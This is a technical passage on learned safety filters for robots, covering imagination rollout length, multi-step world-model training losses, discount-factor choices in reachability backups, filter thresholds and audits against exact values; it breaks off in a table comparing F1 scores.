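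The CQL critic, which lowers the values of actions that the recordings do not support, prevented fewer failures than the standard latent filter. General pessimism is therefore not a substitute for finding the uncertain transitions. The experiment did not test whether stopping rollouts at uncertain transitions would have worked as well as penalising them.

Penalties can also make safe places look dangerous. The car may escape by leaving the square, and the area outside is safe but unfamiliar because the recordings end at the border. To avoid penalising these escapes, Seo and colleagues tracked the car's true position and removed the penalty outside the square. That position comes from the simulator, so a robot with only camera images would need another way to recognise that leaving is safe.

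Neither stopping nor penalising helps if the uncertainty estimate stays low while the error grows, as it did in the recurrent models of Berger and colleagues. A fixed upper limit on H is therefore useful even when the rollout length adapts.

### The case for long rollouts

Some researchers have recently argued that short rollouts are an overreaction to compounding error. The experiment by Sims and colleagues supports part of this argument by showing that truncation alone can ruin the learned values. With an accurate model, longer rollouts reduce this damage because the critic updates more of the states where shorter rollouts would have ended.

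Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) go further in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*. Instead of penalising uncertainty, they train an agent across many plausible world models and let it use its history to adapt to the one it is in. Their rollouts can last several hundred steps, and their method generally matched or outperformed leading conservative methods on two sets of standard benchmarks. Besides increasing H, they normalised the world model's activations to limit compounding error and adapted the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty. Frauenknecht and colleagues (2025) likewise achieved much longer rollouts by tracking and limiting the error.

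Another argument for long rollouts is specific to safety values. A systematic error enters the value at any rollout length, but a long rollout makes its consequences visible because the engineer can watch the imagined car turn too sharply and compare it with a real one. With one-step rollouts, the same error is spread over thousands of transitions that each look nearly perfect.

These arguments justify testing longer rollouts, but not adopting them by default. The benchmark results come mainly from models that predict physical quantities such as joint angles and speeds, and from agents that maximise rewards. A latent model trained on images may drift towards familiar scenes without any visible sign of error. A long rollout would then fill the store with plausible states that do not follow from the chosen actions, and the critic would give them full weight in training.

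The strongest candidates for longer rollouts are tasks where failure develops slowly and the dynamics damp out errors. An open bag that hangs almost still may take several seconds to tip far enough to spill, while small errors in its predicted swing fade. If the drift curve for such a task levels off well below the filter's tolerance, 60 or 100 steps may be safer than 25. With toppling blocks, a tiny error can change which way a block is predicted to fall, so rollouts that long would mostly add outcomes that might not match what the real blocks do.

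## Training the world model on its own predictions

A shorter imagination horizon limits how much drift reaches the critic but does not change the world model. An engineer can also train the model to drift less by feeding its own predictions back to it as inputs.

Most world models learn by teacher forcing. The model receives a latent that the encoder inferred from a recorded image and predicts the next one, and the loss compares this prediction with the latent inferred from the next image. The following training step starts from that inferred latent rather than the prediction. In imagination, only the first step starts from an inferred latent. The other 24 steps of a 25-step rollout start from the model's own predictions, which contain errors that were absent from its training inputs.

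Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, describe how errors compound in a model that generates video of robot arms. The model generates each clip from a history that includes its own earlier, flawed clips, and within seconds a bowl turns into a shapeless blob. They argue that more recordings would not fix this, because recorded histories never include the model's mistakes. More data could still reduce the one-step error, and therefore the drift, but it would not train the model to recover from its own earlier errors.

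Both main types of world model in latent safety filters train on one-step predictions. The recurrent type follows Dreamer, a family of agents that learn behaviour from imagined rollouts. At each step, the model predicts a probability distribution for the sampled part of the latent, and the loss pulls this prediction towards the distribution the encoder infers from the image. The next step uses the encoder's values instead of the predicted ones. DINO-WM uses plain teacher forcing, predicting the next frame's latent from recorded frames.

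*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) has the same mismatch. It plans robot movements with LeWM, a joint-embedding world model that learns to predict latents without reconstructing images. The planner applies LeWM's predictor H times in a row, while the training loss applies it once.

### The multi-step loss

A multi-step loss starts from an inferred latent z(t) and runs the model for N steps on the recorded actions, with no correction on the way. It compares each prediction with the latent that the encoder infers from the recorded image at that step:

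loss = w₁‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖² + w₂‖ẑ(t+2) − z(t+2)‖² + … + w_N‖ẑ(t+N) − z(t+N)‖²

The weights w_k determine how much each step counts. With N = 1, the formula reduces to teacher forcing. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a weighted sum of two losses, a teacher-forcing loss over all the recorded frames and a rollout loss for predictions two or more steps ahead, each with its own weight.

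A one-coefficient model shows why minimizing the two losses can give different results. Suppose a car coasts parallel to a road, so its sideways offset never changes. The encoder reads the offset from each image with a small random error. Across the recordings, the true offsets have mean zero and variance 0.9, and the reading errors have variance 0.1. The model predicts the next reading as *a* times the current one, and the correct value of *a* for a rollout is 1.

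A one-step fit chooses a = 0.9. A tenth of the variation in the current reading is error that will not recur in the next image, so the best single prediction shrinks the reading by 10%. A rollout, however, repeats the shrinkage at every step, although the reading error entered only once. A ten-step loss with equal weights penalises the repeated shrinkage and settles on a coefficient of about 0.985. The table follows a car whose true offset is 1 and whose first reading is correct:

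| Training loss | Coefficient | One-step loss | Predicted offset after 25 steps | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.900 | 0.190 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Ten steps | 0.985 | 0.197 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The ten-step fit has a 4% higher one-step loss than the one-step fit, but after 25 steps it has drifted about a third as far. More recordings would not help the one-step fit, which would move closer to 0.9. If the encoder made no reading errors, minimizing either loss would give 1. The multi-step loss's advantage here depends on a systematic fault that lowers the one-step loss.

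Suppose an obstacle 25 steps ahead blocks all offsets above 0.5. The real car will hit it if it drives straight. The one-step model predicts that the car will pass, while the ten-step model predicts the collision. Shorter rollouts would not correct the one-step model's error, because the critic would still apply the same coefficient repeatedly through its own targets. A multi-step loss also changes every single-step prediction, so it can improve a safety value even when the critic trains on short rollouts.

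The multi-step loss can also expose errors that are barely detectable after one step, such as the excessive turning rate of the faulty car model. After 20 steps of random steering, the squared position error is typically thousands of times as large as after one step. If the recorded driver holds a full turn instead of steering randomly, the 20-step error is about twenty times larger still. Recordings with sustained turns would therefore make the loss much more sensitive to this fault, and they would also resemble what the safety policy does.

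### How many steps, and with what weights

A longer training rollout trains the model on larger errors, but the benefit can level off after a few steps. Alrasheed and colleagues trained predictors on top of frozen video encoders and tested whether the model could rank an expert's next actions above random alternatives. They counted a target as within range if the expert's actions ranked above at least 90% of the alternatives. With the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, moving from one-step to five-step training extended the range from five to ten steps. Training on up to 20 steps extended it no further, and no training length helped with the VideoMAEv2 encoder.

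Part of this plateau may come from the test. The model imagined only five steps during the ranking, so the results could not reflect better accuracy at step 20. The tested distances also went from five to ten to 20 steps, with none in between. When the imagined rollout extended to the target, predictors trained on five and on 20 steps both ranked the expert reliably at 20 steps, the longest distance in that comparison. In another test, the predictor trained on five steps remained reliable at 30, and training on longer rollouts added little. These results suggest that a model does not need training on every horizon it will later imagine. Five steps may be too few for a safety value, however, because judging a near miss is harder than ranking an expert against random actions.

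In *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model*, Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues (2019) compared training with unrolling lengths of 5 and 20 steps in two simulated walking tasks. Agents trained with 20 steps earned higher rewards in both. The loss also trained the policy, so the gain may come partly from changes in the agents' behaviour rather than better predictions.

The weights matter because errors usually grow along the rollout. If the drift followed the bound for L = 1.1, the last three of ten equally weighted steps would supply about 70% of the squared error and would dominate the training loss. *Beyond a single latent space* derives weights that would balance the steps by dividing each squared error by the square of its bound. For L = 1.1, the tenth step would get about 1/250 of the first step's weight. The paper uses this result to motivate a simpler rule, in which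 the weight falls by a constant, hand-chosen factor at each step.

Weights that shrink at later steps suit a planner that looks a few steps ahead and then observes again. They are less suited to learning a safety value. If the car's worst margin comes 14 steps after the last point of escape, the prediction at step 14 decides the value's sign, but the loss barely trains that prediction directly. Equal weights, or larger weights on the steps just before a labelled failure, are therefore worth testing, although they also give the noisiest predictions more influence.

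The rollout length can also vary at random during training. Bardhan and colleagues had their model generate between zero and nine clips of five frames before each training update, so some updates began from almost clean histories and others from badly degraded ones. They compared this with fixed lengths of three and six clips, a narrower random range, and a schedule that lengthened the rollouts over time. On a standard measure of image fidelity, the five versions differed by at most 0.12 decibels for the external cameras and 0.18 for the wrist camera. The fixed length of three clips scored slightly higher than the others on both. Training on generated histories seems to matter more than how the rollout length is chosen, at least for this model.

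### Where the gradients go

Training adjusts each weight in the network according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. In a multi-step loss, an early prediction affects the loss at its own step and at every later step. The gradient includes all these effects if it passes through the whole rollout. If training instead treats each predicted latent as a fixed input, the model learns to recover from an error but gets no signal about how the earlier prediction caused it.

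In the coasting example, the second approach gives a coefficient of about 0.980. Drift after 25 steps is then 0.39, compared with 0.32 for full gradients and 0.93 for the one-step fit. The second approach therefore achieves most of the reduction in drift without gradients through the rollout, although the proportion would differ in a large network.

Full gradients are hard to control when the motion is unstable, because the same factors enlarge both errors and gradients. For the toppling block, whose lean grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, the effect of an early change grows about 360-fold over ten steps and 127,000-fold over 20. A few recordings of such motion can dominate an update. Rao and colleagues, who trained their drone model on 20-step rollouts, capped the size of the gradient at 0.5. A cap limits an update's size, but the unstable recordings may still determine its direction.

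Bardhan and colleagues avoid the problem by training the world model with reinforcement learning. After the generated prefix, the model produces 16 continuations from the same history. They score each one against the recorded video, and the update moves the model towards the better ones and away from the worse ones. No gradient has to pass back through the chain of clips. Extending the scored part from one clip to three worsened the results, which they attribute to extra noise from compounding errors.

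The encoder computes the targets, so if it is also being trained, training can lower the loss by changing the targets. Shrinking all latents to a tenth of their size would cut the squared error by a factor of 100 without improving any prediction. Rao and colleagues warn of the extreme case, in which the encoder gives nearly every input the same latent and the multi-step loss falls almost to zero.

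Published models deal with this in several ways:

- DINO-WM and the models of Alrasheed and colleagues keep a pretrained encoder frozen, so the targets never move.
- Many joint-embedding models take their targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which *Beyond the Next Step* (2026) describes as typical.
- *Beyond a single latent space* lets gradients reach the targets and relies on an extra loss term to keep the latents spread out. *Zhengrong* (2026), a world model for planning from images, does the same with a different spreading term, and adds a loss for rollouts that restart from a state the model predicted partway through.
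- Rao and colleagues project their predicted latents onto random directions and penalise any departure from a standard bell curve along each one.

A frozen encoder is the simplest choice for a safety filter because the margin network and the drift test keep the same latent space when the loss changes. However, training cannot add details that the encoder leaves out.

### Results on long rollouts

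The recurrent models in current filters descend from PlaNet, a 2019 world model by Hafner and colleagues that had a multi-step loss for sampled latents. This loss, called latent overshooting, compares the latent distribution predicted several steps ahead with the one the encoder infers once the later image is available. For predictions beyond one step, gradients update the prediction but not the encoder's inference. Hafner and colleagues found that overshooting helped several other types of model, but that their final agent, which used the recurrent state-space model, did not require it. This gives some reason to doubt that overshooting would help the car filter, which also uses a recurrent state-space model. But PlaNet planned with frequent new observations, which is less demanding than learning from long rollouts.

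Sodhani and colleagues used a looser comparison. A recurrent network summarised the whole imagined trajectory as one vector and the real trajectory as another, and the loss was the distance between them. They trained models on ten-step image sequences of a simulated running robot. On 50-step test sequences, the model with this consistency loss assigned a higher likelihood to the real observations than the same model without it. However, a summary of a trajectory may miss a single bad step, which can be enough to determine a safety value.

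Rao and colleagues measured how much worse their drone model's predictions became when it used its own outputs as inputs. They divided the error of a free rollout by the error under teacher forcing at the same step. At step 60, three times the training length, the ratio was about 1.4 for their latent model and 2.4 for a baseline that predicted the physical state directly. The two models predict different things, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of the multi-step loss. Poor one-step predictions can also lower the ratio by increasing the denominator, so interpreting it requires the absolute error as well.

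The latent model's average position error was 5.56 m when an ordinary network translated latents into physical states. When Rao and colleagues built equations of motion into the translation, the error fell to 1.43 m without any change to the latent model. For robots with partly known physics, adding equations may remove more error than using a better training loss. The equations were easy to add here because the drone model received estimates of position, speed and orientation instead of images.

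Bardhan and colleagues provide the clearest before-and-after test, because they started from a finished world model and continued its training on its own rollouts. The model, Ctrl-World, predicts the views of two external cameras and one wrist camera from a robot's actions. They tested it on held-out recordings, generating 70 frames from a single observed state, or about 11 seconds of motion. The table gives image fidelity in decibels, where higher is better, for the whole image and for the parts that show manipulated objects or the robot:

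| Part of the image | External cameras, before | External cameras, after | Wrist camera, before | Wrist camera, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 23.0 | 24.4 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
| Objects | 22.3 | 23.6 | 18.5 | 19.9 |
| Robot | 17.6 | 19.3 | 25.5 | 27.2 |

Every part of the image improved, so the gain did not come only from a steadier background. By this measure, the objects improved slightly less than the whole image, and the robot improved more. On a second measure, based on perceived similarity, the relative gain for objects in the external views was somewhat larger. The new model still degraded over time, but more slowly.

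The reinforcement learning itself may account for little of this. Bardhan and colleagues also trained the model on its own histories with ordinary regression towards the recorded frames. In a separate comparison over ten clips, the reinforcement-learning version scored 25.52 decibels on the external cameras and 20.40 on the wrist camera, while the regression version scored 25.35 and 20.17. An engineer with limited computing power could reasonably try regression first, since the full method took two days on eight high-end processors.

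*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) includes a smaller comparison, which replays 100-step action sequences from six simulated tasks in three models and shows the predicted images. The predictions look similar early on. Later, a model trained only on its own recursive predictions stays closer to the recording than a LeWM-style model does, but loses some details that the paper's own training method preserves. Because there is only one recording per task and the images are compared by eye, the results support the direction of the effect but give little information about its size.

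### When the future branches

A squared-error loss can make a world model miss possible failures. If the same input can lead to several outcomes, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, as Bardhan and colleagues show in deriving their method. Suppose a leaning block ends upright (0 degrees) nine times out of ten and flat on the table (90 degrees) otherwise. The best prediction under this loss is a lean of 9 degrees, where no thin block comes to rest. A margin network that marks leans above 45 degrees as failures would classify this prediction as safe.

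An absolute-error loss, such as the one in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, is instead minimized by predicting the median. In this example the median is 0 degrees, so the prediction leaves out the rare fall.

Averaging over possible outcomes also lowers a one-step loss, but outcomes differ much less after 0.05 seconds than after a full second. A multi-step loss adds terms for the later moments, where averaging lowers the loss most. It can even create different targets for the same input in a system without randomness. Suppose small errors in an imagined rollout have erased the difference between a block just left of its balance point and one just right of it. The model then receives the same input in both cases, but the recordings supply opposite targets, so it learns to predict something between them.

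Training the world model on its own predictions may strengthen the drift towards familiar states that Berger and colleagues observed in recurrent models. A model whose predicted state no longer matches the real one reduces its expected error by predicting the usual outcome, which in most safety datasets is that nothing fails.

Models that predict distributions can represent both outcomes, which is a reason to use latent overshooting or a similar loss instead of one based on the distance between points. The safety backup must still give enough weight to the rare outcome. To test for averaging, an engineer can choose recorded states from which some trajectories failed and others did not, run many rollouts from each, and compare the share that ends in failure with the recorded share. A deterministic model needs slightly different starting states, since it would otherwise give the same result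 every time.

### Predictable latents and missing details

An encoder trained jointly with the model can also lower the multi-step loss by discarding details that are hard to predict. For example, a gripper's height above a block, to the nearest millimetre, may be nearly impossible to forecast ten steps ahead, so the loss falls if the encoder drops it. The terms that keep latents spread out do not necessarily prevent this, because variation in lighting or background can provide the spread.

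Losing this detail would be serious for a safety value, since that millimetre may determine whether the block falls. The drift test would still show an improvement, because both the predictions and the targets would omit the detail. A more revealing test is to run the margin network on real images, without imagined rollouts. If a margin network trained on the new latents misses more labelled failures than one trained on the old latents, the encoder has probably discarded something relevant. Image reconstruction, which Dreamer-type models also learn, helps the encoder keep visible details, but a few pixels at the point of contact have little effect on the reconstruction loss.

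### Average drift and the rare failure

The multi-step loss averages over the recordings, most of which are uneventful. Suppose 5% of the training segments contain a failure, and a new loss increases error by 50% on those segments but reduces it by 30% on the rest. If both groups had the same error before, the average falls by 26%, and the model looks clearly better even though its predictions have become worse where the safety value changes sign.

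Oversampling segments that end in failure gives them more influence during training, but it biases the model's predictions when the same state can lead to different outcomes. If failures make up half of the training segments but a tenth of the real outcomes from some state, the model will predict failure too often from that state, and the filter may intervene needlessly. Near-misses from the same situations should therefore get the same extra weight as the failures, to keep their proportions correct.

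A world model can predict more accurately after additional training and still be too optimistic about how well a policy performs. Bardhan and colleagues used their world model to evaluate three robot policies on three tasks, with 11 imagined attempts and five real ones for each combination. The correlation between imagined and real progress was 0.80 before the additional training and 0.82 after it, a negligible change given so few real attempts. Both versions of the model made the tasks look easier than they were. This optimism is a concern when imagined rollouts are used to learn which states are safe.

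None of these training studies learned a reachability value. They measured prediction error, image quality, rewards or success at reaching a goal, and any of these can improve while the number of unsafe states labeled safe stays the same or grows. As with drift in general, researchers could measure the effect on a safety value by comparing learned values with the simulated car's exact value, provided the world models differed only in their training loss.

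## Setting the discount factor

The discount factor γ changes what the critic computes from the predicted margins, whereas a shorter rollout or a better training loss changes the predictions themselves. Lowering γ can reduce the effect of drift because it gives less weight to distant margins, which depend on the longest chains of predictions, but it also gives less weight to real failures that are distant.

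### Why the backup needs a discount

Without γ, the safety backup can leave values stuck too low. Suppose an arm can hold a bag level forever by alternating between two latent states. Both states have a margin of +1, but an untrained critic assigns each a value of −1. Those values stay at −1 no matter how many times the undiscounted backup runs.

The discounted backup of Fisac and colleagues gives the current margin a weight of 1−γ, which pulls both states towards +1. The backup is a contraction, so applying it once multiplies the largest difference between any two value functions by at most γ. After n passes, each of the two states has a value of 1 − 2γ^n, which becomes positive after 5 passes with γ = 0.85, 69 with γ = 0.99 and 6,932 with γ = 0.9999.

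### Failures that a low discount factor hides

Suppose the margin is +1 until a certain failure k steps away and −1 from then on. The value at the failure is −1. One step earlier, the backup gives (1−γ)(+1) + γ(−1), or 1 − 2γ, and each earlier step repeats the mixing. At k steps from the failure, the value is

V = 1 − 2γ^k

This matches interpreting γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step. The episode lasts until a failure k steps ahead with probability γ^k, and otherwise it ends with a worst margin of +1. The value is therefore negative only if γ^k exceeds one half. With γ = 0.95, that holds for failures up to 13 steps ahead, so a state 14 steps from an equally certain failure counts as safe.

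The depth of the failure also affects how many steps ahead the value becomes negative. If the margin drops from a to −b after k steps, the value is a − (a+b)γ^k, which is negative only when γ^k exceeds a/(a+b). With γ = 0.95, a drop from +1 to −1 gives a negative value up to 13 steps ahead, but a drop from +1 to −0.1 does so only one step ahead. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls from 68 steps to nine.

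Discounting can raise an avoid-only value but never lower it. The undiscounted backup returns the lower of ℓ(z) and the best next value. The discounted backup mixes that result with ℓ(z), which is at least as high, and any increase can then raise the values of earlier states. If the world model is exact and training converges, the only sign error discounting can cause is therefore to classify an unsafe state as safe.

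### The reach-avoid form errs towards caution

The usual reach-avoid backup has the opposite bias. It mixes in min{ ℓ(z), m(z) }, the score for stopping immediately, and stopping before the target counts as not having arrived. Suppose the path is safe throughout, with a failure margin of +1, and the target margin rises from −1 to +1 on arrival after k steps. The discounted value is then

V = −1 + 2γ^k

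With γ = 0.95, the value is positive only if the target is at most 13 steps away. A state 14 steps from a reachable parking space is therefore wrongly classified as unsafe.

Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any γ below 1, every state whose discounted value indicates success belongs to the true reach-avoid set, and that raising γ can only add states to this discounted set. Under mild conditions, the discounted set approaches the true one as γ approaches 1. They point out that the avoid-only form lacks this guarantee.

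The theorem applies to the exact solution of the backup, so a trained network can still be too optimistic. Hsu and colleagues compared their networks' predictions with the outcomes of following the learned policies in simulators with exact dynamics. The false-success rates were 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a car and 20% for a lunar lander. These errors occurred despite the caution built into the backup, and none came from a world model.

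### How much model error a discount removes

A bound on the model's contribution follows from comparing two discounted values. V belongs to the real system, and V̂ is what the critic would learn from the world model if training converged. Let Δ be the largest difference between them in any state, and let ε be the largest one-step error in any state under any action. The margin changes by at most 1 per unit of latent distance. Minima and maxima cannot enlarge a difference, so one backup gives

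Δ ≤ γ (Δ + Sε)

The Δ on the right is the difference between V̂ and V at the predicted next state. The term Sε covers the change in V between the predicted and the real next state, where S is the steepness of V. Solving for Δ gives at most γSε/(1−γ). If the real dynamics stretch distances by a factor of at most L per step, with L at least 1 and γL below 1, the steepness bound from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* limits S to (1−γ)/(1−γL). The factor 1−γ cancels, which leaves

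Δ ≤ γε / (1 − γL)

This is a worst-case derivation for systems without randomness, not a measurement. For ε = 0.01, it gives the following trade-off:

| γ | Steps ahead at which a certain failure (+1 to −1) still gives a negative value | Error bound, L = 1 | Error bound, L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 0.99 | none |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 100 | none |

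If the margin lies between −1 and 1, no value can be wrong by more than 2, so bounds above 2 are uninformative. With L = 1, the bound is about 1.4 times ε times the number of steps in the second column. Looking further ahead therefore raises the possible error in proportion, much as a longer rollout does. Keeping the bound at 0.2 over 68 steps would require a one-step error of about 0.002.

A persistent error can reach the bound. Suppose the arm can hold the bag level indefinitely with a margin of +1, but the model predicts that the margin falls by 0.01 per step, whatever the arm does, until it reaches −1. The correct value is +1, but the learned value is +0.94 with γ = 0.85, +0.81 with 0.95, +0.14 with 0.99 and −0.98 with 0.9999. In this case, a lower discount factor prevents a safe state from being classified as unsafe.

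Now suppose that the real bag sinks in this way but the model predicts that it stays level. The learned value is +1 for every γ, although the bag will spill after about 100 steps. With γ = 0.95, the difference Δ between the learned and the correct discounted value is only 0.19. But the correct discounted value is +0.81, which is itself a false safe, so the learned value can have the wrong sign even when Δ is small.

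The simulated car allows a direct comparison of the two effects. For a car heading straight at the obstacle, the tightest turn gives the largest possible margin at every step up to the closest approach, so the discounted value can be computed exactly. The table shows how far the car is from the obstacle's centre when its value changes sign. It covers the correct turning rate of 1.25 radians per second and the faulty model's rate of 1.5:

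| γ | Correct model | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 m | 0.68 m |
| 0.95 | 0.84 m | 0.81 m |
| 0.99 | 0.97 m | 0.92 m |
| 0.9999 | 1.02 m | 0.96 m |

The true last point of escape is 1.02 m from the centre. Lowering γ from 0.9999 to 0.95 cuts the effect of the faulty turning rate by more than half, but it moves the boundary almost 20 cm towards the obstacle. Even with the faulty model, γ = 0.9999 comes closest to the true distance. At γ = 0.99, discounting alone shifts the boundary nearly as far as the turning error does at γ = 0.9999.

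The result could differ if the model instead underestimated the turning rate. It would then place the boundary too far out, and a lower γ might happen to bring the boundary back to the right place. The two errors would be unlikely to cancel elsewhere, so lowering γ is not a reliable correction.

### The argument for a shorter planning horizon

Research on planning offers a more general argument for a low discount factor. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) showed that when a model is estimated from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning with the true horizon. A longer horizon increases the number of policies that could come out as best, which raises the risk of choosing one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

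That risk also exists for a safety policy, since the backup selects the actions with the highest predicted values. The rest of the argument applies less well to safety, because an ordinary policy only has to rank its actions correctly, while a safety filter also needs the value to have the correct sign, which a low γ can change.

A shorter horizon also removes less error from a safety value than from a sum of rewards, because the safety value depends mainly on the step with the worst margin. If that step is 14 steps away, shortening the average episode from 10,000 steps to 1,000 removes little of the relevant error. Shortening it to 20 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.95, can hide a failure at that step.

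### Published settings and schedules

Most published latent filters finish training with γ at 0.9999. Nakamura and colleagues used this setting for the car and both robot-arm experiments, and Seo and colleagues reached it through a schedule in their manipulation tasks. Cao and Bansal do not report their γ. At the car's 20 steps per second, 0.9999 gives a negative value for a failure that is certain to happen almost six minutes later, which is much further ahead than any of these tasks requires.

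Schedules raise γ during training because starting with a high γ makes early training slow. Hsu and colleagues found that starting at 0.99 made convergence extremely slow and that the network could not learn the value well. Their schedule starts at 0.8 and halves the gap between γ and 1 after each twentieth of training, until γ reaches 0.999999. Halfway through training, γ is about 0.9998. At 0.8, values that are wrongly low recover within a few backups, and only states within about three steps of a failure as deep as their current safety margin have negative values. As γ rises, the negative region spreads outwards, and each stage starts from the previous stage's solution.

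A schedule is not always necessary. In one experiment, where a simulated point had to reach a box without hitting obstacles, Hsu and colleagues kept γ at 0.9999 throughout and obtained a largely correct value. That problem had only two state variables, though, and an image-based critic may be harder to train.

The schedule affects how training reaches the final value, but the final γ determines which equation that value satisfies. If the critic converges at γ = 0.9999, the last row of the trade-off table applies, whatever the starting γ. A schedule from 0.85 to 0.9999 can therefore make training more stable without offering much protection against model error.

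It is better to base the final setting on the number of steps in the approach to failure. If the margin falls from a to −b over k steps, γ has to exceed (a/(a+b))^(1/k). The car needs up to 26 steps to reach a forbidden strip, so γ must be above 0.974 for a drop from +1 to −1 and above 0.996 for a drop from +1 to −0.1. A setting of 0.999 would cover both cases. For L = 1, it gives an error bound of 10, compared with 100 at γ = 0.9999, but this is still too high to guarantee anything. These formulas assume a constant margin before the failure, so if the margin falls gradually, it's safer to compute the discounted backup directly from the recorded margins.

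The choice of γ also depends on the length of a time step. If the control rate doubles, each step covers half as much time, so keeping the same horizon in seconds requires replacing γ with its square root. For example, 0.99 becomes about 0.995.

An engineer can test the choice of discount factor by training critics with final γ values of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 in the same world model. With exact training, the avoid-only value can only fall as γ rises, so the set of unsafe states can only grow. States classified as unsafe only at a higher γ may lead to slow failures or reflect errors in the long predictions. Recorded trajectories through those states can help distinguish the two. If some continue safely for a long time, model error is the likely cause, but a recorded failure does not prove that failure was unavoidable.

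### A discount that keeps the boundary exact

Reach-avoid problems have an alternative formulation, in which discounting does not move the boundary between success and failure at all. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, multiply later margins by powers of γ instead of mixing in the current margin. Without the disturbances that their version also includes, the backup is

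V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ m(z), γ · max over a of V(z′) } }

Multiplying a number by a γ between 0 and 1 changes its size but not its sign, so the value is positive exactly when the system can reach the target safely. In the earlier example, a target k steps away has a value of γ^k instead of −1 + 2γ^k. With γ = 0.95 and k = 50, the new value is +0.08, while the usual one is −0.85.

Li and colleagues prove that this backup is also a contraction, so it has a single solution and needs no schedule. If γL is below 1, the value is also no steeper than the steeper of the two margins. Their example system has one state variable, x, and multiplies it by 1.01 at every step. The controller can push x by up to 0.01 per step, and a disturbance can push it by up to 0.005. The target lies below −1, and x has to stay above −2. The controller can guarantee success from any x between −2 and 0.5. The undiscounted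 value jumps at 0.5 because above that point the controller can no longer overcome the growth and the disturbance together. The new value has no jump as long as γ is below about 0.990, and its boundary stays at 0.5.

An earlier paper, *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), has the same condition on γL and another value function whose sign marks the reach-avoid set. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) extends the approach to continuous time and multiplies the margins at time t by e^(−γt). In that paper γ is a rate, so a higher γ discounts more strongly, and the steepness condition requires γ to exceed the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion.

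A boundary that is exact in theory can still be hard to learn. With γ = 0.95, a target 90 steps away has a value below 0.01, so a small error in the critic can make a success look like a failure. The opposite error is even easier to make, because the correct value is zero when the system can stay safe forever but never reach the target, and any overestimate then makes it look like a success. Li and colleagues found that a low γ made the learned set too conservative, while a high one destabilised learning. They chose 0.95 for both of their tasks, a two-drone race and highway overtaking. From states that the learned value classified as successes, the policy succeeded in 89% of the drone simulations and 99% of the highway simulations. Those results used known equations of motion, so a learned world model would add its own error.

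The earlier derivation also bounds the error in this formulation. If γL is below 1, the value is at most as steep as the margins, and model error changes it by at most γε/(1−γ), which is 0.19 when γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01. Any learned value above 0.19 then guarantees real success, provided the critic has converged and the margins are correct. With an accurate model, targets up to 32 steps away have values above 0.19. The usual reach-avoid form has the same bound when L is 1, but its value exceeds 0.19 only for targets up to ten steps away.

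Most latent safety filters have no target, and the idea is less useful for them. For an avoid-only value, the backup would be min{ ℓ(z), γ · max over a of V(z′) }. A state k steps from an unavoidable failure with a margin of −1 then has a value of −γ^k, so states that cannot avoid failure have negative values at any distance. But every state that can stay safe forever has a value of exactly zero, because γ^t shrinks future margins towards zero. The critic would therefore give the same value to safe states far from failure and safe states close to it, and the usual filter with a positive threshold would intervene everywhere.

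A filter could instead use a negative threshold. If it intervened at values below −0.1, with γ = 0.95, it would detect such failures up to 44 steps ahead, compared with 13 for the usual form with a threshold of zero. Another option is to make this a reach-avoid problem, with a target where the robot can certainly remain safe, such as a position with the bag upright on the table. The filter would then reject states from which the robot can stay safe but cannot reach that target.

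### The filter threshold as a partial substitute

A positive threshold compensates for some of the optimism that discounting adds to an avoid-only value. In the example where the margin drops from +1 to −1, a filter with threshold τ intervenes when 1 − 2γ^k is at most τ. With the threshold of 0.4 that Nakamura and colleagues used for the simulated arm, the filter intervenes up to 23 steps before the failure for γ = 0.95 and up to 119 steps before it for γ = 0.99, compared with 13 and 68 steps for a threshold of zero.

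Their discount factor of 0.9999 needs no such compensation. Nakamura and colleagues say positive thresholds protect against numerical errors and delays in the system. Cao and Bansal used a threshold of 0.15 in simulation, tuned to balance safety and task performance, and 0.2 on a real arm. The same threshold also has to cover drift, and less of it is left for that if part is already offsetting a low γ.

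The drawback of a threshold is that it applies even in states where discounting causes no error. With γ = 0.95, the car's discounted value at the last point of escape is about +0.19, so a threshold of 0.19 would restore the correct boundary for a car heading straight at the obstacle. But the margin is below 0.19 within 16 cm of the obstacle's edge, and the value cannot exceed the margin. The filter would therefore intervene whenever the car was that close, even if it was driving away.

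No practical threshold can catch failures far beyond the discount horizon. With γ = 0.95, a failure that is certain to happen in 60 steps gives a value of about +0.91. A threshold high enough to catch it would also block almost every safe action.

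## Checking the finished value and correcting it at run time

The right threshold for a filter depends on how far the learned value is from the true value. The critic's training loss does not measure this error, because it compares the critic's values with targets from the same world model. An audit needs evidence from outside the world model, either an exact value or the outcomes of runs on the real robot or in a conventional simulator.

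### Comparing with an exact value

When a system has known equations and few state variables, reachability software can compute a nearly exact value on a grid. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car with five state variables on a race track. Few tasks that need a latent filter are this simple, but an engineer can build a small simulated version of the task, hide its true state from the filter, and compare the learned value with the grid value.

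Nakamura and colleagues made this comparison for the car with one obstacle. Besides the error rates already given, they reported an F1 score and the outcomes of runs from 250 safe starts:

| Measure | Latent filter | Critic given the true state |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |
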